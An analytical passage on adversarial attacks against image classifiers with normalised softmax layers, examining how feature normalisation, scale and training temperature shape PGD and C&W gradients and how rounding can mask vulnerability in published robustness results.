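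The normalised gradient also shrinks in proportion to 1/‖z‖, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding*, because a longer vector has to move further sideways to turn by the same angle. The standard gradient has no such factor, but it still depends on the length of z through the probabilities. The table gives the size of g in the two-class example, with the direction of z held fixed. In the last two columns the correct class is class 2, so the classifier gets the input wrong.

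| Length of z | Standard, input correct | Normalised, input correct | Standard, input wrong | Normalised, input wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.67 | 0.78 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 2.47 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.083 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.00006 | 0.033 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

On a correctly classified input, the standard gradient shrinks much faster than 1/‖z‖, because the probability of the wrong class falls exponentially with ‖z‖. At ‖z‖ = 50, the normalised gradient is about 500 times larger than the standard one. On a misclassified input, the norm of the standard gradient approaches the distance between the two prototypes as ‖z‖ grows, while the normalised gradient keeps shrinking.

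The scale s appears in the formula twice, as a factor in front and inside the probabilities. Increasing s enlarges the gradient in both ways when the input is misclassified. When the input is correctly classified, the factor in front still enlarges the gradient, but the change in the probabilities shrinks it. If there is one wrong class, with a cosine lower than the correct class's by c, the size of the gradient is proportional to s/(1 + exp(sc)), which peaks at about s = 1.28/c. In the example c is 0.2, so the peak is near s = 6.4.

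| Scale s | Size of g, input correct | Size of g, input wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 5.50 |
| 64 | 0.00005 | 17.9 |

In *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding*, Zhang and colleagues derive the same pattern and use it to schedule the scale during training, starting with a larger value and lowering it later.

With more than two classes, the scale can also change the direction of the gradient, because it affects how much each wrong class contributes relative to the others. In the three-class example from the earlier sections, the cosines were 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. At s = 1, the distant class 3 has 20% of the probability assigned to wrong classes. At s = 10 it has less than a millionth, so the gradient points away from class 1 and towards class 2 alone. Xuan and colleagues describe the same effect for an unnormalised softmax with a temperature,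 where low temperatures give more weight to the most easily confused class and high temperatures spread the weight across all the wrong classes.

Finally, under normalised softmax, no class gains influence by having a longer prototype. In the standard gradient, the length of w_k both scales the vector in the sum and changes p_k. Pang and colleagues explain that a class's prototype grows longer if the class has more training images, or images with longer feature vectors. The differences in length may be small when the classes are balanced. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) lists the prototype lengths of three standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The longest prototype was 5% to 7% longer than the shortest. In the two-class example, making the wrong class's prototype 7% longer enlarges the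 gradient by 20% and turns it by about 2°.

Feature normalisation alone removes the radial component and introduces the factor 1/‖z‖. Weight normalisation alone stops differences in prototype length from affecting the gradient, but leaves the radial component in place.

### How much of the standard gradient is radial

How much the projection removes depends on where z lies. With a single wrong class j, the standard gradient is p_j(w_j − w_y). Its component along z is

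g·u = −p_j (w_y − w_j)·u = −p_j ‖w_y − w_j‖ cos φ

where φ is now the angle between w_y − w_j and z. The length of the whole gradient is p_j ‖w_y − w_j‖. Dividing one by the other leaves only cos φ, so the radial share of the gradient is the cosine between w_y − w_j and z. The minus sign means that on a correctly classified input, the standard gradient tells the attacker to shorten z. On a misclassified input cos φ is negative, and the same gradient tells the attacker to lengthen it.

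In the example, w_y − w_j is (1, −1), and its cosine with (4, 3) is 1/(5√2) ≈ 0.14, so the gradient's radial component is about 14% of its length.

Without a bias, the decision boundary is where (w_y − w_j)·z = 0. On the boundary, cos φ is zero and the standard gradient is purely tangential. The radial share rises further inside the region of the correct class. The angle between the standard gradient and its tangential part is 90° − φ, which is also the angle between z and the decision boundary. In the example, z is 8° from the boundary, so the two gradients are 8° apart. If z pointed along the prototype of class 1, the radial share would be 0.71 and the two gradients would be 45° apart.

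An attack therefore usually begins where the radial component is largest, and the component disappears as the input moves to the boundary. The component matters most for inputs that the network classifies confidently because of their angle. A standard softmax can also be confident because z is long, but length does not affect the radial share. Stretching z from (4, 3) to (40, 30) raises p_1 from 0.73 to 0.99995 but leaves the share at 0.14.

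With several wrong classes the result still holds approximately if one of them has most of the remaining probability. Pang and colleagues make that assumption in their own analysis. They reduce the attack on a standard softmax to lowering ‖z‖ cos φ, and the attack on one with normalised features to lowering cos φ. The product rule shows the difference between the two:

∇ₓ(‖z‖ cos φ) = cos φ ∇ₓ‖z‖ + ‖z‖ ∇ₓcos φ

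The first term is the radial part, and its weight is again cos φ.

At the opposite extreme from the boundary, z points exactly along w_y − w_j and the whole standard gradient is radial. Projection then leaves nothing, so the normalised gradient is zero at any scale. The same happens at the ideal end point of training, where the prototypes form a simplex and each feature vector lies on its own prototype. All the wrong classes then have the same probability p, and since the prototypes sum to zero,

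Σ_{j≠y} p (ŵ_j − ŵ_y) = −p K ŵ_y

This vector points in the opposite direction to z. The normalised gradient is zero there, so it gives an attacker no direction to follow. Following the standard gradient only shortens z, which cannot change the label. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, claim to prove that the gradient of cross-entropy on plain cosines is never zero. Their proof rules out a zero caused by p_y reaching 1, but not the zero that occurs here. In practice no feature vector sits exactly on its prototype, and PGD usually starts from a random point near the image, so the attack is unlikely to get stuck there. Close to the prototype, though, the direction of the first steps depends on small imbalances between the wrong classes.

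Xuan and colleagues observed something similar in unnormalised networks trained at high temperatures. Over most of the range they tried, the feature vector's cosines with the wrong prototypes became more equal as the training temperature rose. They argue that the input gradient then points towards all the wrong classes at once and gives an attacker little guidance. If the prototypes also sum to zero, then by the calculation above, most of that gradient only shortens z.

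The radial part of the standard gradient can help z reach the decision boundary. In the example, z reaches the boundary after moving 0.707 in the direction of the standard gradient, but needs 0.714 in the direction of the normalised one. The boundary is a flat surface through the origin and the standard gradient is perpendicular to it, so it gives the shortest route. Shortening z doesn't change the label by itself, but it brings z closer to the origin, where a smaller sideways movement is enough to cross. The same is true in pixel space as long as J is constant. If the normalised gradient is the better guide to a real network, the reason must be that J changes along the way. Pang and colleagues believe it is, and the next section evaluates their attack experiments.

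### Why a smaller gradient is not a defence

If normalisation makes an image's input gradient a hundred times smaller, does PGD become weaker? To first order, a step εv raises the loss by ε v·∇ₓL, and the attacker chooses the v of size at most 1 that maximises this increase.

- Under an ℓ∞ limit, every entry of v can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The best choice is v = sign(∇ₓL), and the loss rises by ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
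- Under an ℓ2 limit, the best choice is v = ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖, and the loss rises by ε‖∇ₓL‖.

Pang and colleagues prove the general version for any ℓp limit. If a positive number c multiplies the whole gradient, then sign(c∇ₓL) = sign(∇ₓL), and dividing the gradient by its length also cancels c. The predicted rise in the loss is c times as large, but v is the same, so FGSM and PGD produce the same adversarial image. Versions of PGD with momentum, which add up gradients over several steps, typically divide each gradient by its ℓ1 norm first, so a constant c cancels there too.

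In the normalised gradient, s/‖z‖ is such a factor at every step. It differs from image to image, but PGD attacks each image separately. With one wrong class, p_j is a common factor too, and the ℓ∞ step becomes

sign( Jᵀ (I − uuᵀ)(ŵ_j − ŵ_y) )

The scale has disappeared from the step altogether. With more classes it remains only through the relative weights of the wrong classes.

There are two exceptions. The first is a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which can happen when s is large. A later section covers this in detail. The second is an attack that uses the gradient's raw size, such as Carlini and Wagner's search.

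Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) show in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that a small input gradient can be a misleading sign of robustness. They tested standard softmax classifiers on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, at ε = 4/255. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image network, a ten-step PGD attack failed on only 0.25% of the images. The gradient's average ‖·‖₁ norm was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the average on the images that withstood PGD was 11.78, almost 400 times as large as 0.030. Yet AutoAttack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to only 34.96%. The ordinary network's tiny gradients therefore marked images on which PGD failed but AutoAttack succeeded.

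### What training changes

The comparison so far, of two losses on one fixed network, describes an attacker who takes a finished classifier and chooses which loss to follow. The attacker can make this choice by accident. Ranjan and colleagues implemented normalisation as a layer after the features, which passes gradients back automatically. In a classifier with unit prototypes and no bias, deleting that layer would not change any predicted label, but PGD would then follow the standard gradient.

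Training a network with the normalised loss changes J, z and the prototypes. The gradient formula still holds, but it does not determine the new J.

One thing that theory does suggest is that feature vectors get longer. A training step of size η moves z to z − ηg. Since g is perpendicular to z, Pythagoras gives

‖z − ηg‖² = ‖z‖² + η²‖g‖²

so the new vector is never shorter than the old one. Draganov and colleagues prove this for losses based on cosine similarity. They also prove that the most a step can improve the cosine between two equally long vectors falls with the square of their length, so long vectors slow training down. The result treats z as if training could move it directly. In reality training adjusts the network's weights, which many images share, and weight decay pulls in the other direction.

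Draganov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image. Compared with training images, feature vectors were slightly shorter for CIFAR-10 test images and much shorter for images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes. In *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding*, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with labels and normalised features, and found that the lengths before normalisation were very similar from image to image. The two findings are compatible if length differs mainly between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image. The factor 1/‖z‖ would then vary little within an ordinary test set.

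Longer feature vectors do not have to mean smaller input gradients, however. If the last layer before the classifier multiplies its output by 10, then z becomes ten times as long, and J becomes ten times as large. The two changes cancel in J/‖z‖. It is clearer to write the normalised gradient as

∇ₓL = s (∂u/∂x)ᵀ Σ_k (p_k − 1[k=y]) ŵ_k, with ∂u/∂x = (I − uuᵀ)J/‖z‖

The matrix ∂u/∂x measures how fast the feature vector turns as the pixels change. Training can make a classifier with given prototypes harder to fool only by slowing that turning or by placing the feature vectors further from the decision boundaries, and changing the length of z does neither.

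For a standard softmax, *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) derives an upper limit on the input gradient of a single logit. The limit is a constant multiplied by the length of the class's prototype and by the norm of each earlier layer, which is the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector. Shrinking the weights therefore lowers the limit. In a normalised softmax, the prototype length is fixed at one. If the earlier layers have no biases and use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number scales z and J equally and leaves the input gradient unchanged. Weight decay therefore can't make such a classifier less sensitive just by shrinking its layers.

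Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide evidence on how far training can change the input gradient. They measured its average ℓ₁ norm for three architectures, all with a standard softmax. Two of these, Swin-B and Swin-L, are different sizes of an image transformer.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAttack accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.82 | 34.96% |
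| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.42 | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.73 | 59.56% |

Adversarial training made the gradient 50 to 100 times smaller, and these models kept much of their accuracy under AutoAttack. In a separate experiment, a Swin transformer trained only on clean images, with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. This is consistent with the result about common factors, because AutoAttack includes attacks that ignore the scale of the logits. The penalty must therefore have made the logits themselves less sensitive to the pixels, rather than merely pushing p_y towards 1. The architecture also mattered, since a ResNet-50 with the same penalty reached 30.00% with a smooth activation function but only 6.82% with ReLU.

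These figures show that training can reduce J enough to matter, but they don't show whether training with a normalised softmax does so. Pang and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the network's weights, not its input. They found that adversarial examples, relative to clean images, produced larger weight gradients with their method than without it. This is evidence about which images the network learns from, but it doesn't establish the size of the input gradient. A fair comparison between normalised and standard networks should measure ∂u/∂x, because the gradient of the loss also depends on s and on how close p_y is to 1.

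## Which way adversarial perturbations point

An untargeted attack has no chosen target, but its gradient still favours some wrong classes over others. In the feature-space gradient Σ_{j≠y} p_j (w_j − w_y), the weights add up to 1 − p_y. Dividing by that total gives

g / (1 − p_y) = Σ_{j≠y} q_j w_j − w_y, with q_j = p_j / (1 − p_y)

The q_j are positive and sum to one, so the first term is an average of the rival prototypes, with more weight on the more likely rivals. Each step therefore pushes the feature vector away from the correct prototype and towards this average. The factor 1 − p_y does not affect PGD's steps.

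q_j equals exp(a_j) divided by the sum of exp(a_i) over the wrong classes, so it does not depend on the correct class's logit. A CosFace margin lowers only that logit. Adding the margin to the attack's loss therefore changes the size of the gradient but not the direction of a PGD step.

### From many rivals to one

Pang and colleagues start from a more general formula, which also covers TRADES. There the attack moves the prediction away from the clean prediction instead of away from the label. If P_i is the probability of class i for the clean image and p_j the probability of class j for the perturbed one, their Lemma 2 states

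∇ₓL = −Σ_{i≠j} P_i p_j ∇ₓ((w_i − w_j)·z)

With the label as the reference, P_y is 1, the other P_i are 0, and the familiar formula returns.

They then make two assumptions. The correct class has by far the largest probability on the clean image, and one rival, y*, has by far the largest probability among the wrong classes on the perturbed image. Here y* is the label that the finished adversarial example receives. A single term then dominates:

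∇ₓL ≈ −P_y p_{y*} ∇ₓ((w_y − w_{y*})·z)

The positive factor in front does not affect PGD. The inner product equals ‖w_y − w_{y*}‖ ‖z‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between z and the difference of the two prototypes. The prototypes stay fixed during an attack, so PGD lowers ‖z‖ cos φ. Normalising the features also fixes ‖z‖, which leaves only cos φ to lower. Without a bias, the rival's logit overtakes the correct class's when cos φ reaches zero. Pang and colleagues note the resemblance to the C&W loss, which compares the correct class with a single rival.

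For TRADES, the approximation fails at the start of the attack. On the clean image, the terms for (y, y*) and (y*, y) have equal weights and opposite directions, so they cancel, as do the terms for every other pair. The attack therefore has to start from a slightly shifted image, and the approximation becomes accurate only once p_{y*} has risen well above its clean value.

### When no rival dominates

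In a normalised softmax, the probabilities of the two most likely wrong classes have the ratio exp(s(cos θ₁ − cos θ₂)), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles between the feature vector and their prototypes. The scale s therefore determines whether one of them dominates. Suppose there are ten classes with prototypes in a simplex, and a dog photograph has a feature vector with a cosine of 0.5 with the dog prototype, 0.3 with the cat prototype and −0.1 with each of the other eight. At s = 15, the cat class has 98% of the wrong-class probability, and the normalised gradient in feature space is less than 1° from the direction it would have if cat were the only wrong class. At s = 1, the cat class has only 16%, and the two directions are 35° apart.

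This matters for Pang and colleagues' own method, because they leave the scale out of the prediction their attack uses. On a model with unit features and unit prototypes, their approximation then describes the attack poorly, because the step goes mostly away from the dog prototype and only slightly towards the cat prototype.

Having many classes also makes it harder for one rival to dominate. Tariolle and Yger (2026) studied this in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, using black-box attacks on ImageNet that try random changes and keep those that lower the correct class's probability. These attacks drift between rivals. On a ResNet-50, their perturbations had an average cosine of 0.17 with those of an attack aimed from the start at the class the untargeted attack would eventually reach. Fixing on the leading rival after a few steps raised the cosine to 0.87 and the success rate from 43% to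 70%, while a randomly chosen target reduced success to 14%. Targeting the leading rival on the clean image worked almost as well as choosing a target during the attack, which supports treating y* as largely determined by the clean image.

The gradient already provides some of this direction, because it includes a term that points towards each rival class. Accordingly, fixing a target class did not help an attack that estimates gradients from queries, or an attack on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest rival logit.

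An attack can also fail by targeting the highest-scoring wrong class. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) construct a one-dimensional example with two wrong classes. Only one of them can outscore the correct class within the perturbation limit, but the other has the higher score of the two over most of the allowed interval. PGD that targets whichever wrong class currently scores higher finds the adversarial example in only 25% of attempts, even with two restarts. Attacking each wrong class separately avoids the problem, and AutoAttack's targeted attacks do this for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

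### Why a dog becomes a cat

When errors concentrate in one wrong class, that class usually resembles the correct one. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Pengyue Hou, Jie Han and Xingyu Li attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 20-step untargeted PGD. Almost half of the attacked dog images were classified as cats, and over 40% of the cat images as dogs. If the errors had spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would have received about 11%.

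They explain this with the weights in the gradient. For a given image, a wrong class forms a "hard-class pair" with the correct class if its prototype has a high cosine with the feature vector, and an "easy-class pair" if the cosine is low. The softmax turns differences in cosine into much larger differences in weight. In the dog example, the cat prototype has 1.5 times the weight of the aeroplane prototype at s = 1, and 403 times at s = 15. The same reasoning applies to a standard softmax if the prototypes have similar lengths, as they did in the CIFAR-10 networks Hou and colleagues measured.

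However, their proof wrongly drops the push away from the correct prototype on the grounds that its weight vanishes for a perfect classifier. The rivals' weights vanish at the same rate. The mistake doesn't affect which rival pulls hardest, but it does change the direction of the step, which should be along w_cat − w_dog rather than w_cat. With ten prototypes in a simplex, these directions are 42° apart.

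The gradient weights can't be the whole explanation, because the distance to the decision boundary matters too. The dog image's cosine with its own prototype is 0.2 higher than its cosine with the cat prototype and 0.6 higher than its cosine with the aeroplane prototype, so it needs to turn less to be classified as a cat. An attack that gave both rival classes equal weight would probably still cause more misclassifications as a cat than as an aeroplane. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) supports the link with similarity, which it measures outside the classifier. It uses language and image-text models to compare the meanings of ImageNet labels, and picks similar labels as easy targets and distant ones as hard targets.

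Hou and colleagues then gave hard-class pairs more weight in adversarial training, and the share of attacked dog images classified as cats fell to 30.6%. That share is out of all dog images, including those that withstood the attack. About 58% of all test images withstood the same kind of attack on the new model, so most successful attacks on dogs may still end in the cat class, and that proportion may not have fallen.

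### Normalising only the attacker's loss

Pang and colleagues argue that descending cos φ is the more efficient attack, because changing ‖z‖ cannot change the label. In their view, the pixel changes that shorten z barely change cos φ in high-dimensional spaces, so they bring the image hardly any closer to the boundary. An ℓ∞ limit can make an attack on the full loss even less efficient. Suppose that brightening a pixel would raise the loss by 0.2 through the angle but lower it by 0.3 through the length. The sum is negative, so the attack darkens that pixel by a full step, which is the wrong direction for the angle.

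The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a WRN-34-10, a 34-layer wide residual network, with standard training. Every PGD attack was run on the same network, and only the loss it used changed.

| PGD steps | Accuracy, standard loss | Accuracy, features normalised in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.09% | 62.89% |
| 2 | 50.37% | 33.75% |

The second step took away 29 points of accuracy with normalised features, compared with 17 without.

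The result is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the radial component. Pang and colleagues' formula for the normalised attack has no scale, so removing the length of z also shrinks the logits. Smaller logits spread the weight more evenly across the rival classes, which could help or hurt the attack. They also keep p_y away from one, which avoids the vanishing gradients that can stall cross-entropy on confidently classified images. A cleaner test would multiply the unit feature vector by the image's current feature length, treated as a constant. The probabilities would then match those of the standard loss, and the gradient would lack only its radial component.

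There is also a theoretical reason for caution, because with a constant J the standard gradient already gives the shortest route to the boundary under an ℓ2 limit. Descending cos φ can be better only if cos φ stays closer to linear along the attack's path than ‖z‖ cos φ does. That may well be true of deep networks, but it has to be measured separately.

An attack using a normalised loss can find adversarial examples on an ordinary model that an attack using the standard loss misses in the same number of steps. The advantage is mainly speed, since ordinary networks have little accuracy left to lose after a longer attack. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten-step PGD reduces the accuracy of such networks to about 0%.

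Both columns of the table describe the same classifier, with the same decision boundaries, so the lower figure is only a tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy. The test does not show whether normalisation works as a defence. If a defender builds normalisation into the classifier, PGD follows the normalised gradient by default, which on this evidence would help the attacker. Pang and colleagues argue that normalisation helps the defender because adversarial training improves when each attack step produces a harder example, and testing that requires retraining the network.

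### Turning features without a label

An attack on the angle needs neither a rival prototype nor a label. Ghose, Gupta and colleagues (2023) built one that uses only the earlier layers of a network in *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks*. It relies on batch normalisation, a common operation that shifts and rescales each feature to have mean zero and variance one. A vector of d such features has an expected squared length of d. If the features are also close to independent, nearly all vectors have a length near √d, so they lie close to a sphere without being normalised individually.

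The attack turns the feature vector z as far as possible from its starting position z⁰. It can't simply descend the cosine between them from the start, because that cosine is at its maximum there and its gradient is zero. So it has two stages:

1. For the first few steps, it changes the pixels so as to shorten z.
2. For the remaining steps, it lowers the cosine between z and z⁰.

The first stage follows the radial direction, which Pang and colleagues regard as wasted. This works as a first step because a pixel change chosen to shorten z also rotates it slightly, which gives the second stage a gradient to follow.

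Ghose and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet with 40 steps. For the ResNet-50, the attack used only the first 12 of the network's 16 blocks. The table shows accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03.

| Network | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | Angular attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.75% | 69.40% | 1.95% | 23.42% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 75.79% | 8.18% | 13.97% | 0.03% |
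| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 77.21% | 10.23% | 5.03% | 0.04% |

The angular attack beat FGSM on the deepest network, and at a limit of 0.1 it beat FGSM on every network. But PGD is the fairer comparison, because FGSM takes only one step, and PGD was far stronger than the angular attack in every case. Knowing which prototype to move away from evidently makes an attack much stronger. The best single-stage label-free attack left the ResNet-50 with 22.68% accuracy, so the initial shortening seems to help.

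On ResNets without batch normalisation, the angular attack did no better than random noise, while FGSM and PGD worked as usual. The attack also worked on vision transformers, which use a different kind of normalisation, so batch normalisation is not essential. These spheres are inside the network and not at its last layer, so the experiment doesn't test a normalised softmax. It does show that features of nearly constant length give no protection by themselves.

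### Where the features end up

The simplest case for testing whether attacks move features along the difference of two prototypes is a linear network, where J is constant and the one-rival formula predicts a perturbation proportional to Jᵀ(w_j − w_y). In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on artificial data with more classes than feature dimensions. The average cosine between the perturbations found by ℓ2 PGD and the predicted ones was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions.

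The measure used for vision transformers was indirect. If an attack that turns a truck into a car moves the features along w_car − w_truck, it should also change the logits of other classes, such as horse and ship, in proportion to the inner product of each class's prototype with w_car − w_truck. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the features had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had 10.

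The low figure is weak evidence against alignment. With enough dimensions, the prototypes spread out, and in a perfect simplex the prototypes of all other classes are orthogonal to w_car − w_truck. The prediction is then zero for all of them, so the correlation is undefined. The measure therefore works worst for the well-spread prototypes that a normalised softmax favours.

Su and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 until the class means formed a simplex, attacked the training images with untargeted PGD, and grouped the perturbed images by predicted label. Each group's mean feature vector made a small angle with the clean mean of the predicted class, while the means of different classes were 96.4° apart. They call this "cluster leaping". The length of the groups' mean vectors varied from class to class. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the simplex.

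The one-rival formula predicts part of this. A feature vector that starts on its own prototype and moves along w_j − w_y follows the straight line between the two prototypes, so at the far end it points exactly at the rival. But the loss keeps rising beyond that point, and moving further in the same direction could turn the vector up to 42° past the rival. Averaging over images from many classes could hide such overshoots, because they would point in different directions and largely cancel. Su and colleagues also ran a targeted attack from each class to the next, where that cancellation can't happen, and the class means again landed close to the targets. One possible explanation is that the earlier layers, having learned from real images, rarely produce features far from any class.

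*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes an attack designed to align the shift in an image's vector with the difference between the vectors of two class descriptions. The vectors come from CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a shared space. Because the attack aims for this alignment, its results don't show whether ordinary attacks also produce it.

Stevinson, Su and their colleagues measured only networks with standard softmax layers. The equivalent measurement for a normalised classifier would be the cosine between the movement of u and the tangential part of ŵ_j − ŵ_y.

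### What the perturbations look like

The evidence on perturbations against robust models with a normalised softmax is visual. Pang and colleagues show untargeted perturbations of ImageNet photographs for three networks: a standard one, one trained with FreeAT (a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it reuses gradients), and one trained with FreeAT and hypersphere embedding. They judge that the perturbations for the third network have sharper outlines and more concrete details, and agree better with human perception. They give no numerical measure, so the comparison depends on the images shown and the viewer's judgement. Earlier studies had found recognisable image structure in perturbations against robust models in general, so only the difference between the two FreeAT networks could be due to hypersphere embedding, and that difference would not separate the effect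 of normalisation from that of the margin.

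## How the scale factor can hide vulnerability from an attack

The scale s has no effect on which class a normalised softmax predicts, but it does affect the direction of an attack. The same is true of any classifier if someone multiplies all its logits by a positive number c. No decision changes, but the gradient of cross-entropy becomes

∇ₓL = c Σ_k (p_k − 1[k=y]) ∇ₓa_k, with p_k = exp(c a_k) / Σ_j exp(c a_j)

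The scale factor c appears in the loss gradient both as a multiplier in front and inside the softmax probabilities, but only the c inside the probabilities affects PGD's steps. A defender could therefore make a model look more robust to PGD just by multiplying the last layer by a constant.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this effect by dividing the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then running 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD had very little effect. Dividing the logits alone made PGD much more effective. In their main evaluation, the cross-entropy attack APGD-CE left this model with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while the full AutoAttack suite left it with 40.22%.

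### Two ways to lose the direction

A scale can be too large or too small for the attack, and the two failures have different causes.

A large scale factor can hide vulnerability through rounding. Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which stores the correct class's probability, p_y, as exactly 1 once the wrong classes' combined probability falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The correct prototype's coefficient in the gradient, p_y − 1, is then zero. The wrong classes still have nonzero probabilities, because the format can store numbers down to about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the attack still moves towards the wrong prototypes but no longer away from the correct one. At even larger scales, the wrong-class probabilities also round to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow.

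When the correct class has one main rival, the first threshold is at about s = 17.3/m and the second is at about s = 104/m, where m is the correct class's cosine similarity minus the rival's.

The second failure, described in the previous section, is that when s is small, the attack moves towards the average of the wrong classes instead of towards the nearest one.

The dog photograph from the ten-class example used there shows both failures. Its cosine is 0.5 with the dog prototype, 0.3 with the cat prototype and −0.1 with each of the other eight. The last column gives the angle, in feature space, between the attack's step and the step it would take if cat were the only rival class.

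| Scale s | Probability of all wrong classes | Cat's share of that | Angle from the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.90 | 11% | 38° |
| 1 | 0.84 | 16% | 35° |
| 5 | 0.43 | 48% | 18° |
| 15 | 0.05 | 98% | under 1° |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | under 1° |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ (p_y rounds to 1) | 100% | 34° |
| 600 | rounds to 0 | none | no direction |

The attack can't start at s = 600, but the failure at small scale is milder. A step 38° off course still moves the image away from the dog class, so the attack continues but wastes part of its perturbation.

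This photograph is close to its boundary, so rounding takes effect only at a large s. For a photograph very close to its own prototype, the lead is almost 10/9, and the two thresholds are about s = 18 and s = 94. The s = 15 in Pang and colleagues' defence stays below both thresholds for any input, provided the ten prototypes are evenly spread. The s = 64 used in face recognition exceeds the first for some inputs. Half-precision (16-bit) arithmetic lowers the thresholds to about 8.3 and 17.3 divided by the lead, so s = 15 would then exceed the first threshold for a very confident input.

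With unlimited precision, a larger scale would only help the attacker focus on the leading rival class, because the direction of the cross-entropy gradient would approach that of the C&W loss. An attacker can get this limiting direction by using the C&W loss directly, which avoids the softmax and its rounding error.

### High temperature in training only

Xuan and colleagues reported what looked like a large gain in robustness from changing only the temperature. They trained ordinary classifiers with unnormalised logits and divided the logits by a temperature τ during training. They set τ back to 1 for prediction and all attacks. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and attacked at ε = 8/255, with 20 steps for PGD.

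| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.17% | 0% | 16.03% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The same pattern appeared in other settings. As τ increased from 1 to 50, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 0% to 72.92% under PGD, but only from 11.26% to 20.50% under C&W. For a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 0% to 97.75% under PGD and from 31.69% to 39.52% under C&W.

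Their explanation is that high-temperature training makes the wrong classes nearly equal rivals, as described earlier, and that the gradient is small. They set τ to 1 in the attack to avoid weakening the gradient, and took the results as the model's true sensitivity.

Setting τ back to 1 more likely had the opposite effect. Suppose a network trained at τ = 50 gives the correct class a probability of only 0.5 at that temperature and splits the rest evenly among nine other classes. The correct logit must then exceed each of the others by 50 × log 9, or about 110. At τ = 1, each wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which the computer rounds to zero, so PGD cannot move the image from its starting point.

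By the same calculation, a network trained at τ = 10 needs a confidence of at least 0.9997 at that temperature for the whole gradient to vanish at τ = 1. The required confidence falls to 0.78 for τ = 30 and 0.47 for τ = 50. Far more images should pass the threshold at τ = 30 than at τ = 10, which fits the jump in PGD accuracy from 0.56% to 91.09%.

Xuan and colleagues also plotted logits before and after PGD, and at high temperatures the two sets were almost identical. They interpreted this as robustness, but an attack with a zero gradient would also leave the logits almost unchanged.

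Equal weighting of rival classes in the gradient is a weaker explanation, because the softmax responds to absolute differences between logits. In a network that reaches a probability of 0.999 at τ = 50, the top logit leads the others by about 455. If the logits of two rival classes differ by 1% of that lead, one class gets 95 times the weight of the other at τ = 1. Even equal weights would not stop PGD. In Pang and colleagues' two-step experiment, an attack with normalised features and no scale spread its weight widely, yet did more damage than the standard attack. PGD discards the gradient's size, so a small gradient doesn't explain the result either, unless it rounds to zero.

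Dividing the logits by the training temperature during the attack would be the decisive test, but the C&W results already settle part of the question. On the τ = 50 network, C&W succeeded on at least 57% of all test images after PGD had failed on them. The remaining 36.13% accuracy is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and probably a loose one. On the τ = 1 network, the same C&W attack left 19.19% accuracy where PGD left none, so C&W overestimated robust accuracy there by 19.19 points. That error is larger than the apparent gain of 17 points under C&W from τ = 1 to τ = 50.

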